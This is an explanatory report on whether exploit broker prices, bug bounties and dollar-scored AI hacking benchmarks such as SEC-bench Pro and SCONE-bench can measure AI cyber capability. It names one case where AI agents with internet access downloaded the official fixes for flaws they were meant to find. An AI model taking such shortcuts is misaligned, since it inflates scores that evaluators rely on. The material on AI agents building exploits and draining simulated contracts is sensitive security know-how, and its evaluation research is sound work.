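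The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* put the loss to Williams's employer at over $35 million. That figure seems to come from Williams, who told the FBI that two of the eight tools were worth about $35 million, according to Zero Day. He had sold one of those two for about $240,000. Prosecutors sought $35 million in restitution, but in May 2026 the court set it at $10 million, on top of $1.3 million from the plea agreement, Zero Day reported. Trenchant's loss could be far larger than Williams's price even if both figures are accurate, because Trenchant could sell the same tool to several governments, while Williams was selling stolen code anonymously and had few possible buyers.

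### Why lists are a poor guide to sales

Brokers could not afford to pay their top prices often. Zerodium reportedly spent $400,000 to $600,000 a month around 2015, when its standing offer for an iPhone chain was $500,000. Around 2019 it spent $1 million to $3 million a month, and its top offer was $2.5 million. In both periods, a typical month's budget would have bought about one chain at the top price. Crowdfense's 2024 programme had a total budget of just over $30 million, enough for four iPhone chains at $7 million each. Unless these brokers bought almost nothing else, most of their purchases must have cost far less than their top prices.

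Price lists are also advertising. A broker can announce a large offer for free, and pays only if someone delivers an exploit that meets every condition. The grugq (2022), the broker from the iPhone sale, calls Zerodium's lists "brochures". The advertising may work. Prosecutors said Williams chose Operation Zero because it paid the highest rate on the open market. Rivals' suppliers can also see from a high public offer that they might do better elsewhere, so a broker could raise a price partly to make business harder for its competitors.

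Part of an offer may compensate the seller for legal risk. Western researchers who sell to a Russian broker risk prison. That risk grew in February 2026, when the US government sanctioned the Russian broker Operation Zero, as Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026) describes. An American broker might get the same exploit for much less, and the difference would be unrelated to how hard the exploit was to make.

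The secrecy that keeps sellers from comparing what they were paid also limits researchers. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts*, a study of the middlemen in this trade, relied on interviews with anonymous sources. Loeb (2016) found strong distrust between buyers and sellers in Hacking Team's emails. There is also no single type of buyer whose price could serve as the standard. *What Is a Bug Worth?* distinguishes seven types, from governments that want maintenance contracts to ransomware gangs that compare an exploit with other ways of breaking in, and argues that they would pay different prices for the same code.

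An exploit may also bring in more than its first seller is paid. Operation Zero resold Williams's tools to at least one unauthorised user, according to a US Treasury statement reported in Decipher's *Former US Defense Contractor Sentenced to Jail For Selling Exploits* (2026). Williams also recognised some of the code in a South Korean broker's possession. If several customers each paid for the same tool, the $240,000 or $2 million in a contract with Williams would understate the total buyers were willing to pay.

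Any single discount a developer applied to list prices to estimate sale prices would be a guess, because there are so few sales to compare and their terms differ so much. *Confirmed Historical Prices* suggests that brokers pay 30 to 70 percent of their advertised maximum. It credits this finding to Dellago, Simpson and Woods but gives no matched list and sale prices to support it. It then says the Williams case demonstrates the rule, although $162,500 is less than 1 percent of $20 million. In the Hacking Team comparison, sale prices ranged from about 50 to 190 percent of list prices.

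More data of the same kind would help only a little, because the known sales aren't a fair sample. A sale becomes public when secrecy fails or a participant decides to talk, so the buyers and sellers who are best at keeping secrets are missing, and they may well trade the most expensive exploits.

### Does the order of targets hold up?

The price lists could rank exploits correctly even if the amounts are unreliable. An iPhone exploit, for example, may cost more than one for a document reader. The documented sales offer limited support for this. The two iPhone sales brought $250,000 and $900,000, while Hacking Team's purchases for Flash, Adobe Reader and Windows cost between $39,000 and $95,000 each. Williams's sales can't be used to check the ranking because nobody outside the case knows the targets.

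Finer rankings are much less stable. The 2012 Forbes chart put exploits for the major browsers above those for Android, but Zerodium's first list put Android higher. That list also offered $100,000 each for Android and Windows Phone, though Windows Phone had far fewer users. In September 2019 Zerodium offered more for Android than for the iPhone for the first time, but Crowdfense's 2024 list put the iPhone ahead again, and Operation Zero offered the same for both. Crowdfense offered three times as much for Chrome as for Safari in 2019, but by 2024 it was offering slightly more for Safari.

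Some of these changes could reflect improvements in security, such as Android becoming harder to break, and others could reflect what customers wanted that year. The lists don't show which. About the only ranking that holds on all of these lists is that a full iPhone chain is priced higher than an exploit for a browser or a document reader. That would be enough for a developer to decide to include iPhones in its tests, but not to score a Safari exploit higher than a Chrome one.

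Even a correct ranking by price can put important targets near the bottom. Edge devices are the firewalls and similar equipment between an organisation's network and the internet. In *How State Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*, Trend Micro, which sells security products, says these devices have become the preferred target for state-sponsored spies, and considers exploits for them "significantly underpriced relative to the strategic access they provide". The Fortinet exploit from the criminal forum fits that description, since at $60,000 for exclusive use it cost one-fiftieth of what Crowdfense was offering for Chrome in the same year.

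## What a bug bounty pays for

Bug bounties are much more public than broker sales. Software makers publish their rules, and some also publish what they paid. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), the release notes for an October 20 Chrome update, lists individual flaws with the reporter's name and the reward. A developer looking for prices actually paid could find many more of them in bounty records than in the broker trade.

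A bounty is what a software maker pays for help with a fix, rather than the price of an exploit. The maker sets the rate and can change it whenever it likes. Several makers changed their rates in 2026, some of them drastically.

### How Google sets a Chrome reward

Google introduced a new reward structure for Chrome in August 2024 to encourage deeper research, according to its *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*. The table below gives the maximum rewards listed in its *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* as of early 2025 for memory corruption, a class of flaw that can let an attacker tamper with a program's memory.

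| Where the flaw is | Basic report | Good report | Good report showing control over what goes into memory | Good report with a working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the sandbox, or lets an attacker escape it | $25,000 | $35,000 | $90,000 | $250,000 |
| In a highly privileged part of Chrome, such as the graphics process | $10,000 | $15,000 | $70,000 | $85,000 |
| Inside the sandbox | $7,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $55,000 |

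A working exploit for a sandbox escape could earn ten times as much as a basic report of the same flaw. The location of the flaw mattered less, since a working exploit that escaped the sandbox could earn about four and a half times as much as one that stayed inside it.

Google pays for evidence because it saves engineers work. A good report includes the smallest example that triggers the flaw, clear steps for reproducing it, and ideally a suggested patch, which would be useless to a broker's customer. If a researcher sends the important details only after Google's engineers have found the cause, the reward may be much smaller, even though the flaw is the same.

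Google generally pays only for the first usable report of a flaw, and probably won't pay if it would have fixed the flaw anyway. It typically pays nothing to a researcher who has shared the flaw with anyone for a purpose other than fixing it, including by selling it to a broker. A panel decides the amount at its sole discretion. So Google, unlike the company in Schechter's scheme, doesn't promise to buy every valid report at the stated price.

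The stated reward also exceeds what a researcher can expect to earn for finding a flaw. If two people find the same $10,000 flaw and each is equally likely to report it first, each can expect $5,000. AI could widen this gap, because researchers who run the same models on the same code will probably find many of the same flaws.

Bounty programmes offer legal safety as well as money. A researcher who follows the rules, such as attacking only their own computers, can report openly and take credit, without the legal risk of selling to a broker like Operation Zero. Reputation seems to matter a lot. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of more than 3,800 months of data from individual bounty programmes. That analysis found that higher bounties attracted few extra reports, and concluded that researchers mostly had motives other than money. If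 so, the dollar figure leaves out much of what the researcher receives.

The rewards must also fit a budget. TechRadar's *Google will now pay up to $1.5 million* reports that Google paid researchers $17.1 million in 2025, and Pesoli and colleagues note that this was over 40 percent more than in 2024. That total would buy fewer than six Chrome exploits at Crowdfense's top offer of $3 million each.

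### Three rewards for breaking Chrome

Three recent payments show how loosely a bounty is connected to the work behind it:

| Recipient | What the exploit did | Time taken | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher called "Micky", 2025 | Escaped the sandbox using one flaw | Unknown | $250,000 |
| Calif, 2026 | Combined five flaws to reach the graphics process | Three months, part-time | $117,000 |
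| XBOW, 2026 | Combined three flaws to run a program outside the sandbox | Six days | $250,000 |

Calif, a security company, used several AI models, including Claude and Gemini, to find and exploit five flaws. Calif reports in *Journey to Root, Episode I* that three people worked on the project part-time, and that the one who found the flaws had almost no experience with browsers. It estimates that a top company would previously have needed six months to a year of full-time work.

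XBOW, which sells automated security testing, built its exploit chain between August 2 and August 7 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI had rated High but not Critical. AI agents searched the code and developed the stages of the exploit, while XBOW's researchers chose targets, redirected searches and decided which parts to join. Using the model cost roughly $40,000, according to Dolan-Gavitt's *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (2026). That figure excludes wages and whatever the company learned from an earlier submission, which took two months. XBOW's chief executive credited the work to one researcher, according to 中央社's *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), a Chinese version of the company's press release. But Dolan-Gavitt mentions "researchers", so the amount of human labour is unclear.

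XBOW earned more than twice as much as Calif for a much shorter project, mainly because its chain escaped the sandbox completely and could start any program on the Windows machine. Calif's chain reached the process that draws graphics, which has more privileges than the part that handles web pages but is still restricted.

Calif also reported its flaws as it found them. By the time it had a working chain in early May, Google's engineers had already written fixes for at least three of the five. Early reporting is good practice in a bounty programme, but it would have ruined a sale to a broker. Calif doesn't say how Google divided the $117,000. The top rewards for the two stages of its chain total $140,000 in the early 2025 table, so a payment of $117,000 is plausible under those rules. However, Google changed the rules partway through the project.

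Micky earned $250,000 for a single flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000*, and the exploit worked only 70 to 80 percent of the time. XBOW received the same amount for a complete chain because the rules had changed. Under the older rules, Google added the reward for breaking into the sandboxed part of the browser to the reward for escaping it, so a complete chain could in principle have earned $305,000. The 2026 rules set a single reward of up to $250,000 for a complete chain. *Pesquisadores usam IA para encontrar falhas no Google Chrome* (2026), from the small Brazilian news site Jornal 24 Horas, reports that Google now gives at most four awards of this size a year. If so, a fifth chain of the same quality could earn less.

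The reward also did not follow the cost of production. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a Chrome chain would have taken a team of four six to nine months. At $15,000 per person per month, that would cost $360,000 to $540,000, more than the bounty. XBOW spent less than a sixth of the bounty on the model. Google's top reward for Chrome stayed around $250,000 throughout.

Crowdfense offered up to $3 million, twelve times the $250,000 XBOW received. Some of the difference is because Crowdfense's figure was a maximum rather than an actual payment. The broker's offer also dates from 2024, before AI models could do this much of the work. But the main reason is probably secrecy, which XBOW gave up by letting Google fix the three flaws.

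XBOW and Calif had other reasons to take the smaller sum, so their decisions don't show the lowest price a researcher who wanted money would have accepted. XBOW could advertise the result, and plans to spend the prize on security for non-profits. Calif says it had no financial motive and did the work "for fun and peanuts".

### What happened to bounties in 2026

AI's clearest effect was to increase the number of reports. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer tool used in a great many apps and devices, ended their bounty in January after a flood of AI-generated reports. GitHub, which hosts software code, responded to a similar flood by making reports harder to submit. In May it began requiring a working demonstration of each flaw, and in July it split its bounty into a public and a private programme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated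 reports*).

Companies that run bounty programmes for others faced the same problem. Bugcrowd reported that its queue had grown by 334 percent in three weeks, and it began permanently banning people who submitted many careless reports. Immunefi limited newcomers to one report a day until they had earned a reward. Cantina required a deposit with each report and kept the deposit if the report was spam.

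Some of the extra reports were useful. Reports to HackerOne, another of these companies, rose 76 percent in the year to March 2026, according to *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty. Даже Intel перестала платить за найденные уязвимости* (Antipov, 2026). The share of useful reports stayed about the same, while the backlog of confirmed but unfixed flaws grew more than 21-fold. Useful reports can overwhelm a software maker too, because someone has to write the fixes.

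In the spring, HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a programme for flaws in widely shared software, and then cut its rewards. A critical flaw now earns $2,257 instead of $9,250, and a medium one earns $297 instead of $1,843. HackerOne did not blame AI alone for the cuts. Report volume and a limited budget both seem likely causes, since more valid reports leave less of a fixed budget for each.

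Google had two reasons to change its Chrome rewards. By March 2026 it had received more reports than in all of 2025, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). It was also finding many more flaws itself with AI, including a sandbox escape that had gone unnoticed for over 13 years. Chrome versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security flaws, more than the previous 23 versions combined. An outsider's report is worth less to Google if its own system would soon have found the same flaw, and Google said it wanted reports that added to its internal work.

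Google therefore cut the rewards for simpler flaws in the spring and raised some of those for difficult attacks, to direct researchers to flaws that automated tools struggle to find. The new top reward is $1.5 million for a zero-click chain that takes over the security chip in Google's Pixel phones and survives a restart, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*. Google does not appear to have been trying to save money overall, since Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes it as saying that it still prioritised the total it paid out.

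On October 13 Google reversed some of the Chrome cuts. It raised the basic reward for memory corruption from $500 to $2,000 and set rewards of up to $20,000 for more serious flaws (Gangwar, 2026, *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*). Kovacs (2026), in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*, described the change as a new focus on complex memory flaws. The cuts may also have driven away researchers Google wanted to keep, but that is a guess.

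In mid-September, Intel replaced its bounty programme, which had paid between $500 and $100,000 per flaw, with one that offers only a safe way to report flaws and public credit. Antipov notes that Intel gave no public explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether the cause was volume, budget or something else. The headline of Antipov's article still says that AI destroyed bug bounties. People kept submitting reports after the change, and Intel's page showed 25 by September 29.

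OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in November. The midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. The maximum base reward is still $100,000, and a researcher can reach $172,000 only through bonuses for things like report quality and loyalty (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). OpenAI said it wanted to encourage independent researchers to look for flaws in its products. It therefore most likely raised the rewards because a flaw in ChatGPT or its coding tools could now do a great deal of damage.

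OpenAI also promised extra money to researchers whose rewards from the previous 30 days would have been higher under the new ranges. Google applied its October amounts to reports that had been waiting for review since the end of April, so the reward for a basic Chrome report could quadruple because the panel was slow to review it. Brokers and their customers, by contrast, have no reason to raise a price after the sale.

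### When the best bounty is zero

Oyama and colleagues built an economic model to test whether rules against low-quality reports help the software makers they are meant to protect. In the model, researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. The software maker pays a bounty if a researcher finds a flaw first and suffers a breach if an attacker does. Researchers take part only if their expected gain covers friction, which is the trouble of participating, such as preparing a demonstration or risking a deposit. Attackers don't submit reports, so friction doesn't affect them.

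The software maker's expected cost has three parts:

*breach damage + bounties + β × researchers' total search effort*

The last part is the cost of checking reports. The number β is high when each hour researchers spend searching creates a lot of checking work.

More friction drives researchers away, which reduces spending on bounties and checking but lets attackers win more of the races. In the main example, the number of researchers falls from about 26 to 9. If checking costs nothing, the software maker's total cost rises by 9 percent. If β is above roughly 0.21, the software maker benefits because the savings on checking exceed the extra damage. The break-even point drops to about 0.12 if a breach costs a third as much.

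All this assumes that the software maker keeps its bounty fixed. In the main example, a maker that keeps adjusting its bounty doesn't gain from friction, because it can discourage researchers just as well by paying less. This second case matters more for price anchors. With β at 0.2, the increase in friction raises the best bounty from 17.3 to 19.7 units, although the flaws are as hard to find as before. Once β passes about 0.30, the best bounty is too low to attract anyone and the programme effectively shuts down, even though a breach would do as much damage as before.

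Oyama and colleagues don't consider the shutdown realistic, since real programmes decline gradually. But curl's maintainers did shut theirs down, in large part because of the work of checking reports. Their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had already acknowledged months earlier that even a smaller reward would put off some highly skilled researchers. An open-source project is also an extreme case in another way, because its maintainers have to check the reports while its users suffer most of the damage from an attack.

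After the bounty ended, curl still ran on the same devices, and an exploit for it could do as much harm as before. Someone who used the bounty to measure the difficulty or danger of attacking curl would have concluded that it had fallen to zero. Reports also kept coming. By April, curl had received 87 that year, a pace of about 325 a year, and some of the flaws found by AI agents were real.

The model's numbers are illustrative, and some of its assumptions are doubtful. It leaves out junk reports and therefore the main benefit of rules designed to stop them. It also assumes that researchers and attackers look for the same flaws. In RAND's data, the chance that someone else had found a given flaw was under 1 percent after 90 days and about 40 percent after 14 years. If the two groups rarely find the same flaws, losing researchers does less harm than the model implies.

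The software maker also has trouble valuing the flaws it buys. Its records show how many reports it received and what they cost to process. To work out how much damage a report prevented, it would also need to know what the exploit was worth to an attacker, and as Oyama and colleagues point out, no record contains that. An AI developer that used the bounty as a measure of danger would be relying on a price set without this information.

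### Do bounties still rank flaws correctly?

A defender of price anchors could reply, with some justification, that the amounts don't matter much as long as each software maker ranks flaws sensibly. Even after the changes of 2026, Google still paid more for control over memory than for a crash alone, and more for flaws in privileged parts of Chrome than for those inside the sandbox. The Internet Bug Bounty still paid more for critical flaws than for medium ones.

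Bounties can also respond to better defences, as a price anchor must. Chrome's MiraclePtr defence makes one common type of memory flaw very hard to exploit. From Chrome 128, Google stopped paying for flaws that MiraclePtr blocked, but offered $100,115 for a way around it.

The columns in Google's early 2025 table run from a basic report to a working exploit. Roughly the same progression, from finding a flaw to taking control of a machine, matters in OpenAI's thresholds. A developer could use that order, without the dollar amounts, to arrange its tests from easy to hard.

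Using the amounts as weights is much riskier, because the ratios between them change. The Internet Bug Bounty used to pay five times as much for a critical flaw as for a medium one, and now pays nearly eight times as much. The tenfold gap in Google's early 2025 table has changed far more. By the summer of 2026, the top Chrome reward was 500 times the basic reward for memory corruption, and since October it has been 125 times. Google's categories also changed, so these ratios are only roughly comparable, but a model's score could still rise or fall severalfold depending on the month the developer copied the table.

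Bounties may not even rank individual flaws by severity, because other factors can affect the amount. In Google's October 20 release notes, at least one flaw rated High earned $10,000, while several rated Critical have "N/A" instead of a reward. Google found one of those itself, and people or tools at Anthropic and OpenAI reported some of the others. Google doesn't explain the missing rewards, though it has said that companies it already does business with may not be eligible.

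Comparing different companies' bounties is harder still. Before Intel stopped paying, its maximum was $100,000 for hardware and $10,000 for software. OpenAI's maximum base reward is also $100,000. Each company set its maximum for its own products, so the matching figures don't show that breaking an Intel chip is as hard or as dangerous as breaking ChatGPT.

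## AI tests scored in bounties and stolen funds

Several groups of researchers have measured in dollars the hacking ability of AI agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps on their own. Some credit an agent with the bounty that a software maker paid for the same flaw. Others count the money an agent could have stolen. A developer that wanted to base a capability threshold on prices would probably start with a test like these, although the researchers weren't trying to set one.

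### Crediting agents with old bounties

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt 25 open-source systems containing 40 flaws that had each earned someone a bounty, and made three tasks from each flaw. In Detect, the agent received the code and a running copy of the system, and had to find a flaw and write an exploit that stopped working once the flaw was fixed. In Exploit, it received details of one flaw and had to exploit it. In Patch, it had to repair the flaw without breaking the software.

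Agents that succeeded at Detect earned the original reward for reporting the flaw, and those that succeeded at Patch earned the smaller reward for fixing it. They earned nothing for Exploit, because bounty programmes don't pay for that step separately. This is a drawback when measuring danger, since OpenAI's first cyber risk scale treated building an exploit as more harmful than finding a flaw.

The researchers tested eight agents, all using models from the first half of 2025, and allowed three attempts at each task. Five of the eight show the range of results:

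| Agent | Flaws found | Reward | Model cost | Flaws fixed | Reward | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3 | 5 of 40 | $3,720 | $123 | 36 of 40 | $14,152 | $45 |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 2 of 40 | $2,400 | $70 | 36 of 40 | $14,422 | $21 |
| Claude Code | 2 of 40 | $1,350 | $185 | 35 of 40 | $13,862 | $82 |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 of 40 | $1,025 | $203 | 24 of 40 | $11,285 | $66 |
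| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0 of 40 | $0 | $44 | 20 of 40 | $4,420 | $29 |

These scores are now history. The best agent found one flaw in eight, and newer models do far better on harder software.

The researchers report that the agents together completed Detect tasks worth $9,700 and Patch tasks worth $69,508. Both sums count a bounty once for every agent that earned it, whereas a real programme generally pays each bounty only once. Counting each bounty once reduces the totals to $5,825 and $14,793.50.

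When Zhang and colleagues told the agents what type of flaw to look for, the combined Detect reward rose from $9,700 to $18,705, and the o3 agent's reward rose from $3,720 to $6,630. The dollar figure therefore depends on how much help the tester gives, though this hint is somewhat realistic because a bounty hunter could try one type of flaw after another.

### What GPT-5.4 did for $486,000

Chrome's V8 engine, which runs the code in web pages, is a much harder target. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 344 known flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and Firefox's counterpart to V8. Of these, 103 are from V8, and Google had paid a total of $1,540,750 in rewards for 86 of those 103.

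SEC-bench's *OpenAI Codex (v0.115.0) + GPT-5.4 (xhigh)* lists GPT-5.4's results on each of 103 V8 flaws. The model solved 33 and was credited with $486,000 in bounties. Its attempts at all 103 cost about $1,027. Google had paid $55,000 each for six of the flaws it solved, and the model's attempts at those six cost between $1.87 and $17.99 each.

GPT-5.4 did not do the work that Google paid for. To solve a task, an agent only had to write a proof of concept that crashed V8 through the right flaw. Google very probably paid the six $55,000 bounties for exploits, because its early 2025 table lists $55,000 for a working exploit inside Chrome's sandbox and $10,000 for a good report without evidence of control. At the prices Google paid, GPT-5.4's total is $486,000, or more than $470 per dollar of computing. If the six crashes count as good reports instead, the total drops to $216,000.

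Even $216,000 is generous, because the agent received hints. These covered which source files to read, what type of flaw to look for and what kind of crash to expect, but not the original proof of concept or the flaw's exact location. A bounty hunter starts without these hints and doesn't know whether there is a flaw to find.

The flaws were also already public. When the researchers let agents use the internet during the Linux tests, some downloaded the official fix for the flaw they were supposed to find. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux flaws in those early runs, and 106 when the researchers repeated the test offline with stricter rules about the access an attack could assume. Even offline, an agent may remember a fix from training.

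The project earned only one real bounty. While working on the known flaws, the agents found two new ones in V8 and one in Firefox's engine. Google paid $20,000 for one of the V8 flaws after the researchers developed it from a crash into an exploit that ran their own code. Google fixed the other V8 flaw without paying a bounty, and someone had already reported the Firefox flaw.

### Three models on the same flaws

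SEC-bench published the same kind of list for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, in *Claude Code (v2.1.81) + Opus 4.6 (high)*, and for Kimi K2.6, a model with downloadable weights, in *OpenCode (v1.14.19) + Kimi K2.6 (high)*. The costs below are totals for all 103 attempts.

| Model | Flaws solved | Success rate | Bounties credited | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33 | 32% | $486,000 | $1,027 |
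| Opus 4.6 | 22 | 21% | $197,000 | $1,821 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 12 | 12% | $53,000 | $709 |

The models rank in the same order by number of flaws solved and by bounty value, but the gaps are much wider in dollars. GPT-5.4 solved almost three times as many flaws as Kimi K2.6 and was credited with nine times as much bounty money. Some of that difference is informative, because the flaws Google pays most for also seem to be harder to trigger. Kimi K2.6 failed on all twelve of the $55,000 flaws.

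The dollar score also leaves out half of the flaws that Opus 4.6 solved, because they carry no bounty. Google may not have owed anyone money for them, perhaps because its own staff or tools had found them. An attacker wouldn't care who found a flaw first, so the lack of a bounty doesn't show that a flaw is less useful to an attacker.

Grading rules also affect the scores. Lee and colleagues later judged new runs with a stricter method and credited GPT-5.4 with 36 V8 flaws and Opus 4.6 with 23. If they had accepted any crash, whatever its cause, the two models would have tied at 42.

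Models have since solved most of the set. GPT-5.5 reached 49 of the 103 V8 flaws. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported SEC-bench Pro scores of 79.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.4 percent for Astra, without dollar totals. A model can earn at most $1,540,750 on the V8 flaws, so the dollar score will soon stop distinguishing between strong models.

### Counting stolen cryptocurrency

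SCONE-bench tests AI agents on smart contracts and doesn't use bounty prices. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and move cryptocurrency without anyone approving each payment. A flaw in one can let an attacker take the money directly, so a researcher can copy the blockchain, let an agent attack the copy and see how much it would have stolen.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues argued that pricing a flaw in ordinary software means guessing how many people use it and how much damage would follow, while a smart contract has a known balance. They also thought money was a better measure than the success rate, because attackers care about how much they can take rather than how many flaws they find. In simulated attacks on one contract, known as FPC, GPT-5 stole $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 stole $3.5 million. Both exploited the same flaw, so a success rate would have scored them equally,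 but Opus 4.5 took more because it also attacked other pools of money with the same weakness.

The benchmark contains 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The agent has an hour to write a script that leaves it with more cryptocurrency than it started with. The researchers convert the gain to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real attack, and count the best of eight attempts.

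Ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts, for $550.1 million. Descriptions of the older attacks might have been in the models' training data, so the researchers separately examined contracts attacked after that data ended. Three models exploited 19 of these, just over half, for at most $4.6 million.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated the test in May with 12 contracts whose exploits became public after January 1, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and stole $35 million in simulation. The next-best model stole about $20 million. Among models since Opus 4.5, the simulated total stolen doubled every 0.7 months. The paper compared only Anthropic models and did not give the cost of the runs.

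The total can't keep doubling every 0.7 months. Starting from $35 million, it would pass $100 billion in about eight months. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) puts the value held in smart contracts at a little over $100 billion, so there would soon be no money left to steal. The test will reach its limit sooner, because it has no contracts left to crack and a model stronger than Mythos can improve its score only by draining more from each one.

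The doubling time also makes progress in skill look faster than it was, because a model that improves enough to exploit one contract holding a lot of money can multiply the total it steals. In the earlier results, the share of newer contracts that the best models exploited rose from 2 percent to 56 percent in a year, a 28-fold increase. The money they stole rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million, a 920-fold increase.

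### How one item can decide the score

In the 2025 results, two contracts accounted for 92 percent of the $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 stole $3.7 million in all, $3.5 million of it from FPC and only about $200,000 from the other 12 contracts it exploited.

BountyBench has the same problem on a smaller scale. The custom agent with Claude 3.7 fixed 24 flaws for $11,285, while the one with GPT-4.1 fixed 20 for $4,420. Claude 3.7's total must include the largest single reward, $7,621.25, because all the other fixes that any agent completed were worth only $7,172.25 together. Without that fix, Claude 3.7's total falls to about $3,664, which is less than GPT-4.1's even though Claude 3.7 still fixed three more flaws.

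The reward that put Claude 3.7 ahead probably had little to do with how hard the fix was. It is exactly a quarter of $30,485, the largest reward for a report, so the bounty programme most likely set it by formula.

To compare scoring methods, suppose a test has ten smart contracts. Nine hold $10,000 each and the tenth holds $10 million. Model A exploits the nine small ones, and model B exploits seven of the small ones and the large one.

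| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 80% |
| Dollars stolen | $90,000 | $10,070,000 |
| Sum of logarithms, in dollars | 36 | 35 |
| Sum of logarithms, in thousands of dollars | 9 | 11 |

Model A has a slightly higher success rate, while model B scores 112 times higher in dollars. Model B is more dangerous to these ten contracts, but that doesn't make it better at hacking unless the high-value contract was also much harder to break.

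Xiao and colleagues compared the losses from 48 contracts in SCONE-bench with several measures of complexity, such as code length, and found almost no relationship. The loss depended mainly on how much money the contract held, so the richer contracts were not noticeably more complex. Code length doesn't measure how well a flaw is hidden, so the richest contracts could still have the flaws that are hardest to find, but the data contain no evidence of this.

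A logarithmic score seems a sensible compromise. The base-10 logarithm of $10,000 is 4 and that of $10 million is 7, so the large contract counts for less than twice as much as a small one instead of a thousand times as much. Model A, with nine small contracts, then scores 9 × 4 = 36, and model B, with seven small contracts and the large one, scores 7 × 4 + 7 = 35.

The result depends on the unit. Measured in thousands of dollars, a small contract scores 1 and the large one scores 4, which puts model B ahead by 11 to 9. The tester's choice of unit determines how much credit the score gives every success regardless of its size, and there is no natural choice. A developer could announce the unit before testing, which would at least prevent it from picking the unit that favoured its own model.

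Cheng and colleagues use a logarithmic scale differently, to plot total revenue. This fits $5,000 and $35 million on one chart, but it doesn't correct for concentration because they add up the dollars before taking the logarithm. Their margin of error doesn't correct for it either. They calculated it by resampling the models, so it doesn't measure how different the trend might have been with another dozen contracts.

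The average amount taken per exploited contract was about $2.7 million on the full set of 405 contracts, about $240,000 on those from 2025, and $2.9 million for Mythos on those from 2026. If a developer set a threshold of $10 million, the result would depend heavily on which contracts happened to be attacked during the period it tested.

### Other smart contract tests

EVMbench, which OpenAI released in February 2026 with the investment firm Paradigm, also scores agents partly in dollars. It uses 117 flaws from 40 security reviews of smart contracts, mostly public competitions that pay people for the flaws they find. Agents searching for flaws receive one score for the share they find and another for the rewards attached to those flaws. In a separate task, agents try to drain a contract's funds. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0 percent on this task, and GPT-5 scored 33.3 percent. OpenAI announced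 percentages but no reward totals.

A flaw can carry a reward without being dangerous. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that reviews smart contracts, found at least four flaws in the EVMbench data that were labelled high severity but that nobody could exploit in practice.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested agents on 22 real attacks that happened after the models came out. The best agent detected 65 percent of the flaws. But when the researchers asked five agents to carry out each attack from start to finish, none of the 110 attempts made a profit.

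This is hard to reconcile with the SCONE-bench results, in which Opus 4.5 had already exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts. Peng and colleagues used models of the same generation or newer. Differences in set-up probably explain much of the gap. SCONE-bench starts the agent with a million units of cryptocurrency, which in the case of ether was worth more than a billion dollars, and gives it a tool that finds the best way to trade one token for another. It also counts the best of eight attempts. Peng and colleagues' agents had to obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. A real attacker would be somewhere in between, since attackers can sometimes borrow a huge sum for the length of a single transaction.

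Small changes to the test setup also affect scores. Peng and colleagues found that changing the software that connects a model to its tools moved detection scores by up to five percentage points. GPT-5.2 scored eight points higher at exploiting contracts when set to think less. In a test scored in dollars, a difference of that size could amount to millions if it included one extra success on a contract holding that much money.

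### Could any of these totals serve as a threshold?

The V8 total does not clearly separate a High model from a Critical one. Suppose a developer had decided that a model became critical at $1 million of the $1,540,750 pool. GPT-5.4 would be well below that line. If Sol and Astra earned the same share of the V8 money as their scores on SEC-bench Pro, Sol would have about $1.22 million and Astra about $1.32 million. Both would be over the line and only 8 percent apart, yet OpenAI rated Sol as High and concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. A line at $1.3 million would separate them, but the developer would have to know their ratings already to choose it.

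The test also leaves out the building of exploits. ExploitBench and ExploitGym cover that step, but neither has a dollar score.

Stolen cryptocurrency is a better measure of harm than a bounty, because the victim loses roughly what the thief gains. But it measures only a narrow kind of harm. Emptying nearly every smart contract in the world would barely reach the level of economic damage that OpenAI's thresholds are meant to prevent. Smart contracts are also unusually exposed, since anyone can read their code and see their balances, so success against them is weak evidence that a model can break into a current phone.

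Xiao and colleagues called their $4.6 million a lower bound on the economic harm that AI hacking could cause. That seems too strong, because they had selected contracts that attackers were known to have exploited. A thief would first have to find such contracts, and people deployed more than 9.4 million contracts on one blockchain alone in the six months to October 2025. The researchers acknowledged that, for this reason, their benchmark could not show whether an attack would be profitable.

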